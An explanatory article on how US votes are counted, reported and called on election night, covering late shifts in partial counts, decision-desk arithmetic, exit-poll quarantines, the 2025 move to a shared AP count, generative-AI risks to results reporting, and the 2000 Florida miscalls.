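# Generative AI in vote counting, results reporting and election-night communication

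## How do votes become a reported result, and why can an honest partial count mislead?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns in the material it was trained on. Most discussion of its effect on elections concerns the campaign, but it also matters after voting ends, while officials count votes and news organisations publish running totals and name winners. The public follows the count through television, search engines, social media and, increasingly, chatbots, which answer questions in ordinary language. A forger can use generative AI to imitate an election official's voice, and a chatbot asked who won may name a winner before anyone knows the result.

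Certification, the formal act by which officials declare the checked totals final, can come weeks after an election. The Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that advises US election offices, says local officials take one to 30 days to certify. Any total that an election office publishes before then is an unofficial result. While counting continues, it is also a partial count, which includes only the votes reported so far. A partial count can be accurate and still show the eventual loser ahead.

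### From the ballot to the certified total

The United States has no national body that collects and publishes election results. Thousands of local offices run elections under their states' rules. The details vary, but the MIT Election Data and Science Lab describes a common sequence in which local offices count the ballots, add up the totals, report them to the state, publish them as unofficial results, and then check and certify them.

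Machines do most of the counting. Voters mark a paper ballot by hand, or use a touchscreen device that prints one, and an optical scanner reads it. Many scanners are in polling places (precincts). Others are in a central office, where staff usually scan the postal ballots too. Hand counting continues mainly in very small places. Verified Voting, a non-profit that tracks voting equipment, estimates in *Hand Counted Paper Ballots* that under 0.17 percent of registered voters in 2024 lived where officials count every ballot by hand. In one common method, a caller reads out each vote, a witness checks the caller, and two talliers keep separate sheets. Hand counting is slow and fallible. In Esmeralda County, Nevada, a handful of officials took more than seven hours to count 317 ballots in June 2022. In an experiment that Verified Voting cites, 46.7 percent of counting teams got at least one race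 wrong.

The precinct's totals then go to the county. Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, describes the process in *How do Poll Workers gather the results from my polling location*. When the polls close, poll workers print the results and post a copy at the polling place. The official in charge of the precinct takes the scanner's memory card, the ballots and the books of voters' signatures to the county office. Staff load the card into computers that never connect to the internet. The county publishes the combined totals and sends them to the state. Most states have their own results page, but Wisconsin had never had a statewide system for unofficial results, according to the Wisconsin Elections Commission's *What to expect on election night* (2022).

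The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that has compiled US results for nearly 180 years, fills the gap. "We've got to do the math ourselves," one of its editors said in 2020, in WHYY's *‘We don’t speculate’*. In 2024 the AP sent about 4,000 vote count reporters to precincts and county offices, according to an AP explainer in Newsday. The reporters submit each new total by phone or electronically, and the AP also gathers figures from state and county websites. The AP says it makes up to 21,000 updates an hour in a general election, in WHYY's *AP has declared winners in elections for nearly 180 years*. The National Election Pool, a consortium of television networks, runs a competing count.

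Most people see the results at the end of this chain, on a news site, on television or in a search engine. Google, for example, shows the AP's figures in its results feature and refreshes them about once a minute. News organisations also use the counts to make race calls, which are statements that a candidate has won and have no legal force. According to *How we declare winners*, the AP calls a race only when the trailing candidates have no path to victory.

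Officials begin the canvass, the check that comes before certification. They compare the number of ballots issued to each precinct with the number cast, spoiled or left unused, and investigate any difference. They also decide which provisional ballots to count (ballots that poll workers set aside because a voter's eligibility was in doubt) and judge what a voter meant by an unclear mark, as the Election Assistance Commission's *Canvassing & Certifying an Election* describes. The canvass almost always turns up discrepancies, so final totals normally differ a little from those of election night. Virginia publishes a log of each change and the reason for it. Once a local board has certified its results, a state board certifies the statewide results.

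Other countries count votes differently. In Britain, officials carry ballot boxes from the polling stations to a counting centre, where staff count by hand, usually through the night. French volunteers count by hand at the polling station as soon as it closes. In Kenya, staff at each polling station count the votes there and enter the totals on a signed tally sheet, which they send to a national centre. Australian officials count at the polling place and then again at counting centres from the following Monday, according to the encyclopedia article *Vote counting machines*.

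Observers can independently check an official result against totals they collect from a sample of polling stations, a method called parallel vote tabulation. It helped to catch attempted fraud in the Philippines in 1986 and Panama in 1989, according to *One Shift, Two Shifts, Red Shift, Blue Shift* (Curiel, Stewart and Williams, 2021), a study of how results came in during the 2020 US election. Media counts in the United States cannot provide this check because they repeat what election offices report.

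### The count and the report of the count

A wrong total on a screen may come from a fault in the count or in how it was reported. Changing the count would require someone to alter ballots, scanners or the county's totals, and then get past the stored paper, the posted printouts and the canvass. A false web page or a bad data feed is enough to change the report. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, likewise notes in *Election Results Reporting Risk and Mitigations* that a successful attack on a public results site would not change the official result but could still damage confidence in it.

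Ordinary mistakes also occur in reporting results. At 9:18 on the morning of 7 November 2020, the election pool's feed credited Donald Trump with 50,238 new votes in West Virginia and Joe Biden with 26,691. That took the state's total to 108 percent of the votes officials eventually certified. The correction came more than 26 hours later. Curiel and colleagues, who recorded the feed every few minutes, found few errors of this kind, and they suspect that media typing mistakes outweigh those of election officials. Conspiracy theorists still used some of the errors. Generative AI almost entirely affects the reporting of results.

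### Why the order of counting moves the lead

An honest partial count can mislead because officials count ballots by place and type, and both correlate with party. If they counted in random order, a few thousand ballots would already give a fair picture of the outcome. When ballots counted later differ politically from those counted earlier, the lead or margin changes. This is a late shift, also called the "blue shift" or "red mirage" in the US in 2020. According to the MIT Election Data and Science Lab, it has tended to favour Democrats mainly because Republican-leaning counties are often small and rural and finish sooner than big cities, and because Democrats have made more use of voting methods that take longer to count.

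Postal voting is the most important of these methods. Before staff can scan postal ballots, they have to verify each voter's identity from the envelope, open it, flatten the ballot, often sort it by type, and copy torn or smudged ballots on to fresh ones. Some states let staff start this work before election day, so postal votes may be among the first reported. Other states forbid it. Curiel and colleagues found that in 2020, four hours after polls closed, states with a ban had reported about 18 percentage points less of their vote than other states, after adjusting for the volume of postal ballots and the deadline for returning them. After two days the difference was still about three points. Late arrivals extend the count further. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld, five to four, a Mississippi law that lets officials count postal ballots arriving up to five days after election day, according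 to the R Street Institute's *What the Watson v. Republican National Committee Decision Means* (2026).

Li, Hyun and Alvarez (2022) report in *Why Do Election Results Change after Election Day?* that in the 2018 elections to the House of Representatives, vote shares moved toward the Democrat in 156 districts after election day and toward the Republican in 34. Six Democrats who trailed the next morning went on to win. Foley and Stewart (2020), in *Explaining the Blue Shift in Election Canvassing*, date the persistent growth of this shift toward Democrats in presidential elections to 2004.

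Leads do not all drift the same way. *Blue Shift, Red Shift?* (Stewart, 2024) shows that in Georgia in 2020, Biden's share of the two-party vote was 55 percent in the first report and 42 percent an hour and a half later, and then slowly recovered. Excluding the earliest reports, his share grew in only 13 states between the close of polls and midnight on the Wednesday. The party gap in postal voting has also narrowed. According to the MIT Election Data and Science Lab (2025), 60 percent of Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans said they had voted by post in 2020, compared with 37 and 24 percent in 2024.

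### A worked example

Suppose a million people vote in a race between A and B. Of these, 600,000 vote in person on election day and prefer A by 58% to 42%. The other 400,000 vote by post and prefer B by 70% to 30%. Officials count the election-day ballots first.

| Ballots counted | Votes for A | Votes for B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (all election-day) | 348,000 | 252,000 | A by 96,000 |
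| 700,000 (plus 100,000 postal) | 378,000 | 322,000 | A by 56,000 |
| 840,000 (plus 240,000 postal) | 420,000 | 420,000 | none |
| 1,000,000 (all) | 468,000 | 532,000 | B by 64,000 |

An accurate count of the first 700,000 ballots shows A ahead by 54 percent to 46, a lead of 56,000 votes. The remaining 300,000 ballots are all postal, and every 100,000 of them add 70,000 votes for B and 30,000 for A, cutting A's lead by 40,000. The lead is gone once 840,000 ballots have been counted, and the last 160,000 give B a winning margin of 64,000.

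If officials count the postal ballots first, B leads throughout, by 160,000 after 400,000 ballots and by 112,000 after 700,000. With 70 percent of the vote counted, the public could therefore see either A ahead by 56,000 or B ahead by 112,000, depending only on which ballots officials counted first.

With 700,000 ballots counted, the useful figure is the margin B needs among the remaining 300,000. B trails by 56,000 votes and has to win those ballots by just under 19 points to catch up, compared with the 40-point margin B has been winning among postal ballots.

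### What "percent reporting" measures

This reasoning depends on knowing that 300,000 ballots remain, and on election night nobody knows the exact number. For years news organisations showed the percentage of precincts that had reported. According to an AP explainer in Newsday, that figure misleads because precincts differ in size, a precinct may count as reporting after sending in only part of its votes, and some states leave postal and early ballots out of the measure. In such a state, A could be eight points ahead in the worked example with 100 percent of precincts reporting and 300,000 ballots still to come.

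The AP now publishes the percentage of the expected vote that has been counted. The expected vote is an estimate of the total number of ballots in a race, based initially on turnout in past elections, population change, voter registration, the competitiveness of the race and the number of people who have voted early. Analysts revise the estimate as returns come in, so the percentage can go down. If 600,000 votes have been counted and the estimate rises from 1 million to 1.2 million, the percentage falls from 60 to 50, even though no votes have been removed.

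An estimate that is too low is more dangerous. Suppose the example's expected vote were 820,000. With 700,000 ballots counted, the display would show 85 percent, and only 120,000 ballots would seem to remain. Even if B won those by 40 points, A would appear to finish 8,000 votes ahead. Postal ballots make this error more likely, because an election office knows how many it has sent but not how many will come back before the deadline.

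### Where generative AI comes in

Most votes are counted quickly. In 2024 it took about two hours to count half of the national presidential vote and about three to count three quarters, although California reported roughly its last third over the following month (Baltz, 2024, *How long did it take to count the vote in 2024?*). Close races are the vulnerable ones, because demand for an answer is highest as soon as the polls close, when the result is not yet known. Just before the midterms of 3 November 2026, Rakich (2026), in *When to expect the results of the 2026 election*, told readers it was "very possible, even likely" that they would go to bed without knowing who had won the House or the Senate.

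Corrections also come late, so a false explanation can do harm before they arrive. Curiel and colleagues point to Bolivia's 2019 presidential election, where people mistook an apparent late shift in the count for fraud, and the mistake contributed indirectly to a coup. That happened without AI, but the worry is that generative AI makes such mistakes easier to cause. Three uses of it account for most of the concern.

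Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered with AI, and a deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event. The fear during a count is that someone will release a fabricated recording of an official admitting to discarding ballots, or a copy of a network's results graphic showing the wrong winner. When a lead shrinks late in the count, viewers want to know why and are receptive to such a fake, while the officials who could refute it are busy counting.

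Template writing, an automated method older than generative AI, fills fixed sentences with numbers from a data table, so errors in the story usually come from the table or the template's rules. A large language model, the type of generative AI that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, writes each sentence anew. It can add a winner, a margin or a cause that is not in the data, and changing one word turns "A leads" into "A wins".

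Chatbots run on the same kind of model, whose training ends before election day. A chatbot that relies on training alone therefore has no information about the result and can only decline to answer or guess. With retrieval, the chatbot fetches web pages or a data feed before answering. This gives it current figures, but its answer then depends on which page it fetches, how old the page is and whether it treats a lead as a victory. In the worked example, a chatbot that fetched an accurate page when 700,000 ballots had been counted and replied that A had won would name the wrong winner, even though its figures were correct.

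## How do news organisations decide that a race has been won?

When a news organisation names a winner before the count ends, a team called the decision desk has made a judgement about ballots that have not yet been reported. The AP's decision desk declares winners in about 5,000 contested races in a general election, and it called more than 11,000 races during the 2026 primaries, according to PBS News Hour Classroom's *Monitoring the midterms* (2026). The AP declares a winner only when voting in the race has ended and the trailing candidates have no path to victory.

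AP waits until the last legal closing time for a race before declaring a winner, so in a state that spans two time zones it waits for the later closing. It also never declares a winner without some data from voters. It can still call a race as soon as polls close if one party has a long record of lopsided victories in the area. In such a race, AP checks several kinds of evidence, including a large survey of voters, to confirm the outcome, according to PBS's *How the AP is able to declare winners* (2024). ABC News also waits until a state's last scheduled closing time to name a winner, according to its *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026).

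### The arithmetic of "no path to victory"

Suppose the leader is ahead by M votes and R ballots are outstanding, meaning that voters have cast them but officials have not yet reported them. If the trailing candidate in a two-person race wins a share s of those ballots, that candidate gains sR votes and the leader gains (1 − s)R. The gap closes by the difference, (2s − 1)R. The trailing candidate wins only if

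(2s − 1)R > M, which is the same as s > 1/2 + M/(2R).

The desk compares this required share with the share it expects the trailing candidate to get. In the worked example, with 700,000 ballots counted, B trails by 56,000 and 300,000 postal ballots remain. B needs 59.3 percent of those postal ballots (1/2 + 56,000/600,000). B has been winning 70 percent of postal ballots, so the desk cannot call the race for A.

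A needs 40.7 percent of the remaining ballots to stay ahead but has been winning 30 percent of such ballots. A decision desk that was sure of both figures could call the race for B while every results page still showed A ahead.

If M is larger than R, the required share exceeds 100 percent and the race is mathematically over. Desks rarely wait that long, so they have to estimate both the number of outstanding ballots and how those ballots will split. Too low an estimate of the outstanding ballots can hide a late shift, as the example of an expected vote of 820,000 showed. Suppose the desk believes that only 90,000 ballots are outstanding when the true number is 300,000. B then seems to need 1/2 + 56,000/180,000, or 81.1 percent, which is 11 points more than B has been getting, so a call for A looks safe. But B goes on to win by 64,000.

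| Ballots the desk believes are outstanding | Share B seems to need | Forecast if B wins 70% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (the true number) | 59.3% | B by 64,000 |
| 140,000 | 70.0% | tie |
| 120,000 | 73.3% | A by 8,000 |
| 90,000 | 81.1% | A by 20,000 |
| 50,000 | over 100% | A by 36,000 |

If 90,000 ballots really are outstanding, the desk could underestimate B's share of them by ten points and still be right about the winner. That margin does not protect against an error in the number of ballots. If the desk has overlooked more than 50,000 ballots, about 5 percent of the final vote, its call for A is wrong.

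Where minor candidates win some of the vote, the desk can use the lead that the trailing candidate needs among the outstanding ballots, which is M/R, or 18.7 points in the example. Desks also apply the test separately to different places and types of ballot, because the remaining ballots seldom resemble those already counted.

Singh (2026), in *Explainer-How US news organizations will make midterm race calls*, describes retracted race calls as rare but lists three. In 2018 the AP withdrew its call in California's 21st Congressional District after the Democrat T.J. Cox overtook the candidate it had declared the winner. Decision Desk HQ, a commercial firm that counts votes and calls races, withdrew a projection in the 2025 race for mayor of Seattle. In 2026 it withdrew another, in a Democratic primary in New Jersey's 11th Congressional District, after election-day vote counts moved the race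 away from the candidate it had projected to win.

### Declaring and projecting

The AP describes its calls as declarations and rejects the word "projection". It does not name likely or apparent winners. Other organisations' calls do not affect its decisions. In 2000, the networks named a winner in Florida, but the AP did not. It declared Joe Biden the winner of the 2020 presidential election four days after election day, and Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 election at 5:34 on the morning after election day. If a candidate claims victory before the AP has made a call, the AP reports the claim, adds that it has not declared a winner, and explains why.

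According to OPB's *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years* (2024), the AP never bases a call on a concession speech alone, although a concession is sometimes the last piece of evidence it needs. It may also hold off on calling a race when the top two candidates are within half a percentage point of each other, unless it concludes that a recount could not change the result.

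The AP has two labels for a race it has not called. According to WHYY, "too early to call" can describe a competitive race in which officials are still counting substantial numbers of ballots. A race may be "too close to call" if no winner is clear even when only provisional and late-arriving postal ballots remain. The worked example is too early to call at 700,000 ballots, but it would never be too close to call because the final margin is 6.4 points.

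Television networks combine vote counts with past results, surveys of voters and their own statistical models, and name a "projected" winner once they regard the outcome as a statistical certainty. Decision Desk HQ makes a projection only when its team agrees unanimously and its head of data science approves, according to Singh.

The two approaches differ less in practice than their vocabularies suggest. The AP's declarations also depend on estimates of uncounted ballots, and its 2018 retraction shows that those estimates can be wrong. The AP stands out for its public commitment to wait for certainty, which slows its declarations.

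Audiences may not notice the distinction, because other outlets rewrite the AP's wording. On the morning after the 2026 midterms, the live results page in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) carried a report on the Nevada governor's race under a headline ending "AP projects". In an October 2026 poll that Singh cites, more than 60 percent of Americans had at least some confidence in news organisations to report accurate results, but only 32 percent had high confidence.

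### Exit polls and the quarantine

Before officials report any votes on election day, exit polls give news organisations data on how people voted. Interviewers stand outside randomly selected polling places and approach, for example, every fifth or ninth voter who leaves. Those who agree fill in a confidential questionnaire and put it in a box.

In the worked example, even an accurate exit poll of this kind could mislead. It would show A with 58 percent, A's share among people who voted in person on election day, but A finishes with 46.8 percent once the 400,000 postal votes are included. Interviewers at polling places never meet people who vote by post, so pollsters in many countries also survey early and postal voters.

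Combined surveys also have errors, because some kinds of voter refuse interviews more often than others, which skews the sample even if every respondent tells the truth. In 2024 the AP's survey, VoteCast, reached 139,938 registered voters. According to AP-NORC (2025), its 5 p.m. estimate on election day had Republicans ahead by 0.2 points in the national House vote, which they won by 2.7. On average the survey put the Republican share 2.3 points too low and the Democratic share 0.8 points too high, an error of about three points in the margin. An error of that size could point to the wrong winner in a close race, though not in one won by 20 points. ABC News may therefore use survey data to project a race only when the margin is large, and it makes most of its projections from actual votes.

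Early samples are weaker still, since they leave out everyone who votes later in the day. In 2004 the first exit-poll figures in the US presidential election pointed to a big victory for John Kerry. Websites published them while people were still voting, and many Democrats went home expecting to celebrate, but George W. Bush won. According to Pew Research Center's *Can the Exit Polls be Fixed?* (2006), MyDD, a blog that posted the figures, crashed repeatedly as a million people tried to reach it. Such leaks mislead readers and may persuade people who have not yet voted that the race is over.

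The National Election Pool, which ran the exit poll, responded in 2006 with an exit-data quarantine. It let only a few reporters examine the early data in a closed, windowless room, took away their mobile phones and barred them from contacting anyone outside until after 5 p.m. Eastern time.

Beaujon, in *Exit poll data will be examined in 'quarantine room'*, sets out how the system worked on election day in 2012:

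1. At 11 a.m. representatives of ABC, CBS, NBC, CNN, Fox and the AP entered the room, which had no telephone or internet access.
2. For six hours they studied the interviews as the data arrived.
3. At 5 p.m. they could send the data to their own newsrooms, while interviewing continued, especially on the West Coast.
4. From then on, the newsrooms could report general trends among voters. They had to withhold the exit-poll results until polls closed.

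The fourth step matters because the sealed room protects the data only until 5 p.m. Eastern, which is 2 p.m. in California. The first polls to close on election night, in parts of Indiana and Kentucky, close at 6 p.m. Eastern. For several hours after 5 p.m., the public depends on the newsrooms to keep their promise.

ABC News describes the 2026 rule as a strict embargo until 5 p.m. Eastern and does not refer to a sealed room. It planned to publish its first findings about voters and their views at about 5:45 p.m., and the full tables for each state after that state's polls closed. Pollsters then adjust the survey to match the actual vote, so the figures readers see late in the evening can differ from those analysts saw in the afternoon.

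The quarantine works because only a few people hold the data, and their employers want to receive it again at the next election. It has no effect on outsiders who produce their own figures. In 2016 VoteCastr, a company outside the consortium, produced estimates of the vote in several swing states, which the online magazine Slate published while polls were open.

### Embargoes with the force of law

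Some countries back the embargo with criminal law. Section 126A of India's Representation of the People Act 1951 bans conducting exit polls and publishing their results, by any means, during a period that the Election Commission sets. The period runs from the opening of the polls on the first day of voting until half an hour after they close on the last. Offenders face up to two years in prison, a fine or both. India votes in phases, so the ban can last for weeks, as it did in the 2024 general election, when it ran from 19 April to 1 June.

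Britain's rule, section 66A of the Representation of the People Act 1983, applies until the polls close. It covers statements about how people have voted, and forecasts of the result, if they are based on information from people who have already voted, or "might reasonably be taken" to be. It can therefore cover an exit poll invented with generative AI as well as a leaked one. The Indian section refers to the result of an exit poll, so it is less clear whether it covers invented figures.

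The United States has no equivalent, and the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press would make one hard to defend in court.

Civic groups that run a parallel vote tabulation (a quick count) have a similar problem, because their analysts may know the likely winner hours before the election authority announces anything. A leak from an incomplete sample could set off premature celebrations or protests and would damage the group's claim to neutrality. Some groups therefore ban phones in the room where analysts work on the sample. Like the American quarantine, the ban controls a few known people for a few hours. The Indian and British laws apply to the whole public, but the authorities have to find an offender before they can punish one.

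### The move to one count in 2025 and 2026

In 1993 six American news organisations jointly created the Voter News Service to conduct exit polls and count votes, and they disbanded it after its failures in 2000 and 2002. The AP then contracted to count votes for five television networks until 2008, according to the Southeast Missourian's *AP contracted to count votes on election night*. Exit polling went to the National Election Pool, which hired the firm Edison Research. Fox News and the AP left the pool in 2017, and for several elections the networks relied on two rival vote counts and voter surveys.

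Both rivalries ended in October 2025. TheWrap's *Top News Networks Shift to AP Data for 2026, 2028 Elections* (2025) reported that ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC had agreed to join Fox in using the AP's vote data for those elections. The big broadcast networks had not all shared one data vendor since 2016, according to Axios (2025). The pool's competing count, which contained the West Virginia error of 2020, thus lost its main customers. That month the polling firm SSRS also bought Edison Research and introduced the Voter Poll, which combines the methods of Edison's exit poll and the AP's VoteCast, according to SSRS (2025).

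The Voter Poll was first used in the November 2025 elections and first tested nationally in the 2026 midterms. According to WGAU's *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026), SSRS planned about 75,000 interviews by phone and online across all 50 states between 22 October and election day, and about 25,000 more at polling places in 15 states. It recruited many participants at random from official lists of registered voters and contacted people again on election day if they had not yet voted. One supplier, Verasight, provided 52,414 of the interviews. Verasight (2026) lists the seven organisations that used the poll on election night.

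The table shows news organisations' arrangements for calling races on 3 November 2026. Most entries come from Singh, who surveyed newsrooms two days earlier. NPR's comes from Pratz (2026), *How NPR makes race calls in the 2026 election*.

| Organisation | Vote count | Who decided the race calls | Used the Voter Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | its own | its own desk | yes |
| ABC, CBS, CNN, NBC | AP | each network's own desk | yes |
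| Fox News | AP | its own desk, for all statewide races and for control of the House and Senate | yes |
| MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) | AP | AP | yes |
| Wall Street Journal, NPR | AP | AP | not among the seven |
| New York Times | AP, plus precinct data for competitive races | AP for most races; its own review of competitive ones | not among the seven |
| NewsNation, The Hill, Newsmax, X | Decision Desk HQ | Decision Desk HQ | not among the seven |
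| Reuters, Bloomberg | other organisations | none of their own | not among the seven |

Election figures from the Associated Press (AP) are also used outside newsrooms. They appear in Google's results feature and, under a deal made in May 2026, go to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, according to Awesome Capital's *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026).

### A verified source and a single point of failure

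One argument for a common count is that few organisations could afford to collect results from thousands of local offices separately and do it well. A common count also means that viewers who switch channels see the same totals. When two networks show different numbers for the same race, it is usually because one feed is a few minutes behind, but someone who already suspects fraud may see the difference as evidence. David Scott, who is the AP's head of elections and runs the business that sells the data, used this argument when the networks signed up, saying that they should serve voters "with one source of accurate and trusted results".

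The objection to relying on one count is that a mistake now reaches almost every screen at once. When organisations count separately, a typing error by one makes its figure differ from the others, and an analyst can investigate. With only one count, someone has to notice that the figure itself is implausible. Even the impossible West Virginia total of 2020 went uncorrected for more than a day.

Separate decision desks give only partial protection. Each network makes its own judgement, so desks with the same data can reach different decisions. Fox was already using the AP's count when it called Arizona early for Biden in 2020. But if the shared total is wrong, every desk starts with the same wrong margin. If the desks also share an estimate of the expected vote, they can all make the same 90,000-ballot error, and five matching calls would look like independent confirmation. Any bias in the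 shared Voter Poll likewise reaches all seven of its users. A shared survey can also fail, as in 2002, when the computer system that handled the exit-poll data crashed and the pollsters never fully completed the poll.

Decision Desk HQ is the main remaining check on the AP's count. It collects about 80 percent of votes from official election websites, using automated software or people watching the pages, and reporters supply the rest. It can expose an AP typing error, but a mistake by an election office will probably appear in both counts. State and county websites allow a further comparison, and the canvass eventually corrects the official figures. A shared count is therefore a reasonable way to get accurate totals, as long as decision desks still check them against the official pages before calling a close race.

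### Which safeguards bind a chatbot or an anonymous account?

Every safeguard in the American system is voluntary. News organisations wait for polls to close, hold back exit-poll data and withdraw false calls because they have promised to, and because they would lose credibility or access to the data if they broke that promise. A chatbot company can adopt the same rules, but the agreements between the networks do not require it to.

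A chatbot with the AP's vote count can report the margin, but the margin alone does not show whether the trailing candidate can still win. To determine that, the chatbot needs the AP's race call or a reliable estimate of the outstanding ballots. It also needs an instruction never to infer a winner from a lead.

A broadcaster that withdraws a call can tell the audience that heard it, but a chatbot gives its answer in a private conversation, and the user may have closed it and passed the answer on before the company finds the mistake.

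Anonymous accounts are not bound by any promise and have little credibility to lose. The quarantine denies them real exit-poll data until 5 p.m., but they can invent figures and easily use generative AI to make them look like a network's internal document. The quarantine also prevents the few people who know the true figures from publishing them to refute the fake. But it lets newsrooms warn the public in advance that any supposed leak of a network exit poll before 5 p.m. is almost certainly false, because their own staff have not yet seen the data.

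The warning is weaker after 5 p.m., because hundreds of people may have seen the figures by then and a leak becomes plausible. Indian or British law would still forbid the post while voting continued, but either is unlikely to be enforced against an account under a false name in another country. On X, such an account's claim of victory can appear in the same feed as a call that Decision Desk HQ's whole team has approved.

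## What went wrong with the Florida calls of 2000?

In the early hours of 8 November 2000, five American television networks told viewers that George W. Bush had won Florida and with it the presidency. Earlier that night they had called the state for Al Gore. They withdrew both calls. Bush eventually won Florida by 537 votes out of almost six million, after five weeks of recounts and lawsuits.

CNN asked the journalists Joan Konner, James Risser and Ben Wattenberg for an independent report on the failure, and CBS reviewed its own coverage in 87 pages. In February 2001 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce questioned the heads of the networks and published the record as *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001). The times below come from that record and from Shepard's *How They Blew It* (2001), an investigation for the American Journalism Review.

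| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:00 p.m. | Polls close in most of Florida. The western Panhandle, in another time zone, votes until 8:00 |
| 7:49 to 7:55 | NBC, CBS, Fox, the AP and CNN call Florida for Gore, in that order |
| 8:02 | ABC follows |
| 9:54 | CBS withdraws the call. The AP does so at 9:59 |
| 2:16 to 2:20 a.m. | Fox, CBS, NBC, CNN and ABC call Florida, and the presidency, for Bush |
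| 3:11 | The AP warns that Bush's lead has fallen to about 6,000 votes |
| About 4:00 | The networks withdraw the call for Bush |

After the second call, Gore conceded to Bush, and his supporters waited in the rain in Nashville for his concession speech. As the count tightened, he took the concession back and never gave the speech. Time's *Election 2000* blamed the networks for the episode.

### The call for Gore

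Every desk used data from the Voter News Service (VNS), which the networks and the AP owned. In Florida, VNS interviewed 4,356 voters at 45 precincts, arranged for early vote reports from 120 sample precincts out of nearly 5,900, and collected totals from all 67 counties. Its computer models combined these figures with past results to estimate the statewide lead.

At 7:50 p.m. the model had Gore ahead by 5.4 points. VNS measured how certain the lead was with a "critical value". A value of 2.6 was enough for a call and meant a risk of error of about one in 200. Gore's value was 3.2, and the screen showed the status "Call".

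The true result was practically a tie, so the estimate was off by more than five points. Part of the error came from the exit poll. In Tampa, it overstated Gore's position by 16 points, according to Konner's *The Case for Caution*, an article that draws on the CNN report. Real votes from Tampa could have exposed this, but none had arrived. The desk CBS and CNN shared had returns from only 12 of the 120 sample precincts. By chance, the earliest returns favoured Gore more than the exit poll did, so the analysts concluded that the poll was underestimating him.

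The model also projected the statewide result from the sample precincts by comparing them with a single past election, the 1998 race for governor. In hindsight, the 1996 presidential race or the 1998 Senate race would have been a better comparison.

Absentee ballots added to the error. VNS expected them to make up 7.5 percent of the vote and to be 15.3 percent more Republican than the rest, but they made up 12 percent and were 23.7 percent more Republican. If the 15.3 and 23.7 percent figures describe the candidates' margin, VNS allowed Bush about 1.1 points for absentee votes (7.5 percent of 15.3) when it should have allowed 2.8 (12 percent of 23.7). The shortfall of 1.7 points is about a third of the total error.

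Murray Edelman, the editorial director of VNS, nevertheless considered absentee voting the biggest problem in the model. Shepard reported that experts agreed the exit polls were unbiased, but the Tampa figure and ABC's answers to the House committee contradict this. The absentee vote alone cannot account for a five-point miss.

Some analysts distrusted the model. Christopher Achen, a political scientist working for ABC, had studied why VNS projected the wrong winner of New Hampshire's 1996 Senate race and had devised a rule of thumb to avoid a repeat. He put the chance of a Gore win at about 85 percent, while the model's estimate was above 99 percent. He and two colleagues advised waiting, but every other network had already called Florida for Gore, and ABC did too.

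Gore's lead began to shrink within ten minutes of ABC's call. At 9:07 a VNS operator typed an extra digit and gave Gore 43,023 votes in Duval County instead of 4,302. The typo came more than an hour after the call and could not have caused it, though some politicians and reporters later said it did. It helped to expose the mistaken call, because analysts at CBS and CNN noticed that Gore had 98 percent of the county's vote and telephoned VNS. Once VNS removed the bad figure, the race looked even.

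### The call for Bush, put through the test

At 2:10 a.m. VNS showed Bush ahead by 51,433 votes with 179,713 outstanding, but both figures were badly wrong. On those figures, the race-call formula showed that Gore needed 1/2 + 51,433/359,426, or 64.3 percent, of the remaining ballots. Warren Mitofsky, who ran the CBS and CNN desk, thought the call was easy.

The lead was wrong because of one memory card from precinct 216 in Volusia County. *Glitch led to 'Bush wins' call*, a newspaper article Meyer wrote that November, gives the figures. The card credited Bush with 2,813 votes and Gore with minus 16,022. The real vote was 22 for Bush and 193 for Gore, so the card inflated Bush's lead by 19,006 votes. County staff traced the fault at 1:24 a.m., but VNS still entered the bad total at 2:08, and its figure for Bush's lead jumped from 29,386 to 51,433 in five minutes. A manager was supposed to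 approve any drop of 10,000 in a candidate's vote.

VNS's screens also understated the number of outstanding ballots, which VNS later found was about twice as high. The table gives the share of those ballots Gore needed with each error corrected, using ABC's estimate that the Volusia fault added 20,000 votes to Bush's lead.

| Bush's lead | Ballots outstanding | Share Gore needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51,433 (as shown) | 179,713 (as shown) | 64.3% |
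| 31,433 (Volusia corrected) | 179,713 (as shown) | 58.7% |
| 51,433 (as shown) | 359,426 (twice as many) | 57.2% |
| 31,433 (Volusia corrected) | 359,426 (twice as many) | 54.4% |

ABC told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that it would not have made the call with only one of the two errors. The table makes that plausible, since correcting either error brings the required share below 59 percent. Many of the missing votes were in Broward and Palm Beach, two large Democratic counties.

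Gore nearly erased Bush's lead in the AP's count. When Fox made its call at 2:16, the AP had Bush ahead by 30,513 votes. Over the next 56 minutes the AP added 183,605 votes for the two men, and Gore took 57.9 percent of them, which cut Bush's lead to 1,680. Gore would have drawn level with 58.3 percent.

### Why the AP held back

The AP called Florida for Gore at 7:53 p.m. but did not call it for Bush later that night. For the Gore call, it had few actual votes to go on and relied on the same VNS projections as everyone else. By 2 a.m. it had its own count from reporters in every county's election office, which in Florida was ahead of VNS's and less affected by the Volusia fault. AP editors saw Bush's lead fall from 47,854 votes at 2:12 to 19,005 at 2:27 and decided that Gore could still catch up.

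The networks could have seen the same figures, although none of them subscribed to the AP's special election-night wire. At about 3 a.m. Joe Lenski, Mitofsky's partner on the CBS and CNN desk, went to Yahoo to look up the AP's totals. The state's official returns were also available.

VNS did not call Florida for Bush either. Sheldon Gawiser, the head of NBC's desk, repeatedly asked Edelman why NBC should not make the call. When Edelman could give no reason, Gawiser went ahead. That reversed the burden of proof, because a desk should wait unless it has a reason to make a call.

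### Did the networks copy one another?

Five calls in four minutes looks like copying, and the networks were competing to be first. Tom Johnson, then chairman of CNN's news group, told Konner's panel that the drive to be first "played a powerful role". ABC made both calls while its analysts were still advising caution. John Ellis, Bush's first cousin, led the desk at Fox, the first network to call Florida for Bush. Konner told the House committee that this was a real conflict of interest if Ellis had publicly put loyalty to Bush above his other loyalties, as the committee's questions stated. The committee's Republican chairman, Billy Tauzin, said his investigators had found no evidence of intentional bias.

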